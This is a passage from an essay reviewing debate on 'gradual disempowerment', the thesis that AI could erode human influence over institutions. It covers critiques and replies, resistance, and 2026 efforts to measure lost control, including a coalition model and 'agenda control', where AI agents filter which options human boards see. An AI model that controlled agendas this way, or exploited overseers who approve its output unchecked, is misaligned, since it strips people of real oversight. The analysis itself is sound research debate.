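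The first reader therefore describes Bun in May better. The developers chose the goal, noticed most of the regressions soon enough to fix them, and had a working version to fall back on. The third reader's claim is better as a forecast about other teams, and perhaps about Bun in a few years. Bun's owner can afford to subsidise it, so Bun's experience can't show how competition would affect a small company that has to match its rivals' speed.

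The developers' bargaining power is a separate question. If Sumner had walked out in May, the port would probably have stopped, because it relied on his knowledge of Bun. If agents come to propose, write and review nearly all the changes, a walkout would matter much less. Kulveit and colleagues would have more reason to worry about this loss of bargaining power than about how many lines the developers have read.

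### Whether owners would keep their power

The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that many people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It argues that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and they can have AI invest it for them. Governments can tax whatever the AI systems earn. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, and then agree to prevent it.

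The critic finds the paper's story convincing only if AI is misaligned (doesn't pursue what people want) or if a small group ends up with the power. The critic guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either of those disasters.

Kulveit replied in the comments that nominal owners may have very little control. Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but he can't decide how to spend it. Similarly, an AI system that works for a government will probably serve the institution rather than the person at its head. Another reply, on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. Anthropic's planned share sale would change this for one of those companies. The reply also noted that people who lose their savings today can usually go back to work, which they couldn't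 do if nobody paid for human labour.

One commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. The objection weakens the comparison, since the paper is about losing power without a fight. Duvenaud, who also uses the example of kings, admitted to Wiblin that he has no conclusive account of how people would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth. He makes the more defensible claim that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

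Part of the disagreement is about what counts as misalignment. One of the paper's authors expects safe AI to perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition will stop firms from using the safe kind, even when they know how to build it. The critic considers that a misalignment problem. The two sides could make progress by estimating how much performance firms would have to give up for safety.

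The critic also asks whether losing control would be bad, since well-aligned AI might govern better than people do and refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* goes further and says that peaceful disempowerment need not be bad even if it is inevitable. Both objections question the value of control but don't address whether people would keep it.

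### Whether people were ever in control, and whether they would resist

The economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that nobody was in charge, but that people's combined decisions did most to shape events. When a system treated people badly enough, they stopped cooperating and it broke down. This is a good reply to Cowen, and it also counts against the premise that losing understanding means losing control. If people have had this kind of control for centuries without understanding the economy as a whole, lacking that understanding can't be enough to take it away.

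Mowshowitz does think understanding matters for oversight. He asks what use a human overseer would be if they didn't understand the decisions and expected to lose their job for holding things up. Such a person fails two of the requirements, because they can't judge a problem and have a strong reason not to raise it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a sociologist's objection to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which each loss of influence leads to another and almost nothing pushes the other way. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and thinks that even the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' fear of a collapse can bring it about. He concludes that the future is likely to branch, reverse or jump rather than slide in one direction.

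This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. The original paper does discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail, for example because AI could help a state predict and suppress protests. However, Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and a violent conflict over AI could leave most people with less influence than before.

### Attempts to measure lost influence

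Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of national output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. Duvenaud has also described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that AI usage figures can't distinguish uses that give people power from uses that take it away, and gives AI-written code as an example. Anthropic's figure of more than 90% has this problem, because it would be the same whether the engineers directed the work closely or approved whatever they received.

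The post suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do, and whether they approve AI decisions without really checking them. A workplace survey in *I started with a workplace question* (2026) gives some reason to ask the second question. Daily AI users were the most likely to report habits such as feeling confident after a brief review and deferring to the AI's output. These habits were self-reported, so the survey doesn't show how many errors people missed.

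In January 2026, two of the earlier paper's authors and two Anthropic researchers published a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

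The low figure for software is weak evidence of whether programmers are losing control of their code, because the researchers filter out purely technical work at the start and rate help with technical tasks as no risk to a user's ability to act on their values. They also write that "deskilling is not necessarily disempowering", and give the example of someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. A programmer could lose all understanding of a codebase without appearing in these results. The study also covers individuals in single conversations, while the 2025 paper is about influence over whole institutions.

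*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, comes closer to measuring that. Its model counts decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. Suppose a company's board has five members and decides by majority. Any three can settle a vote, which makes ten groups of three. If AI agents take two of the seats, only one of those ten groups consists entirely of people. The three people still have a majority, but if one of them disagrees, the other two need an AI agent's vote to win.

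AI can also reduce people's influence without taking any board seats. If agents choose which proposals reach the board, five human members may vote freely on a list that leaves out the best option. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. The members could not detect it by counting seats, and would need to know enough about the business to notice what was missing.

*AI for Human Agency*, a research agenda, proposes measuring three losses separately: people can't follow how AI makes decisions, they can't decide without its help, or their decisions have no effect. Researchers could then test the premise by checking whether organisations that suffer the first loss tend to suffer the third later. None of the 2026 studies has done this.

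A loss is also much less serious if people can reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore people's influence. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to test whether they could return decisions to people, which requires keeping the necessary expertise. The insurance company's owner could run such a test by having people decide one week's claims each year. At £60 a claim, this would cost her about £58,000, and she would learn whether she could still find people able to decide claims.
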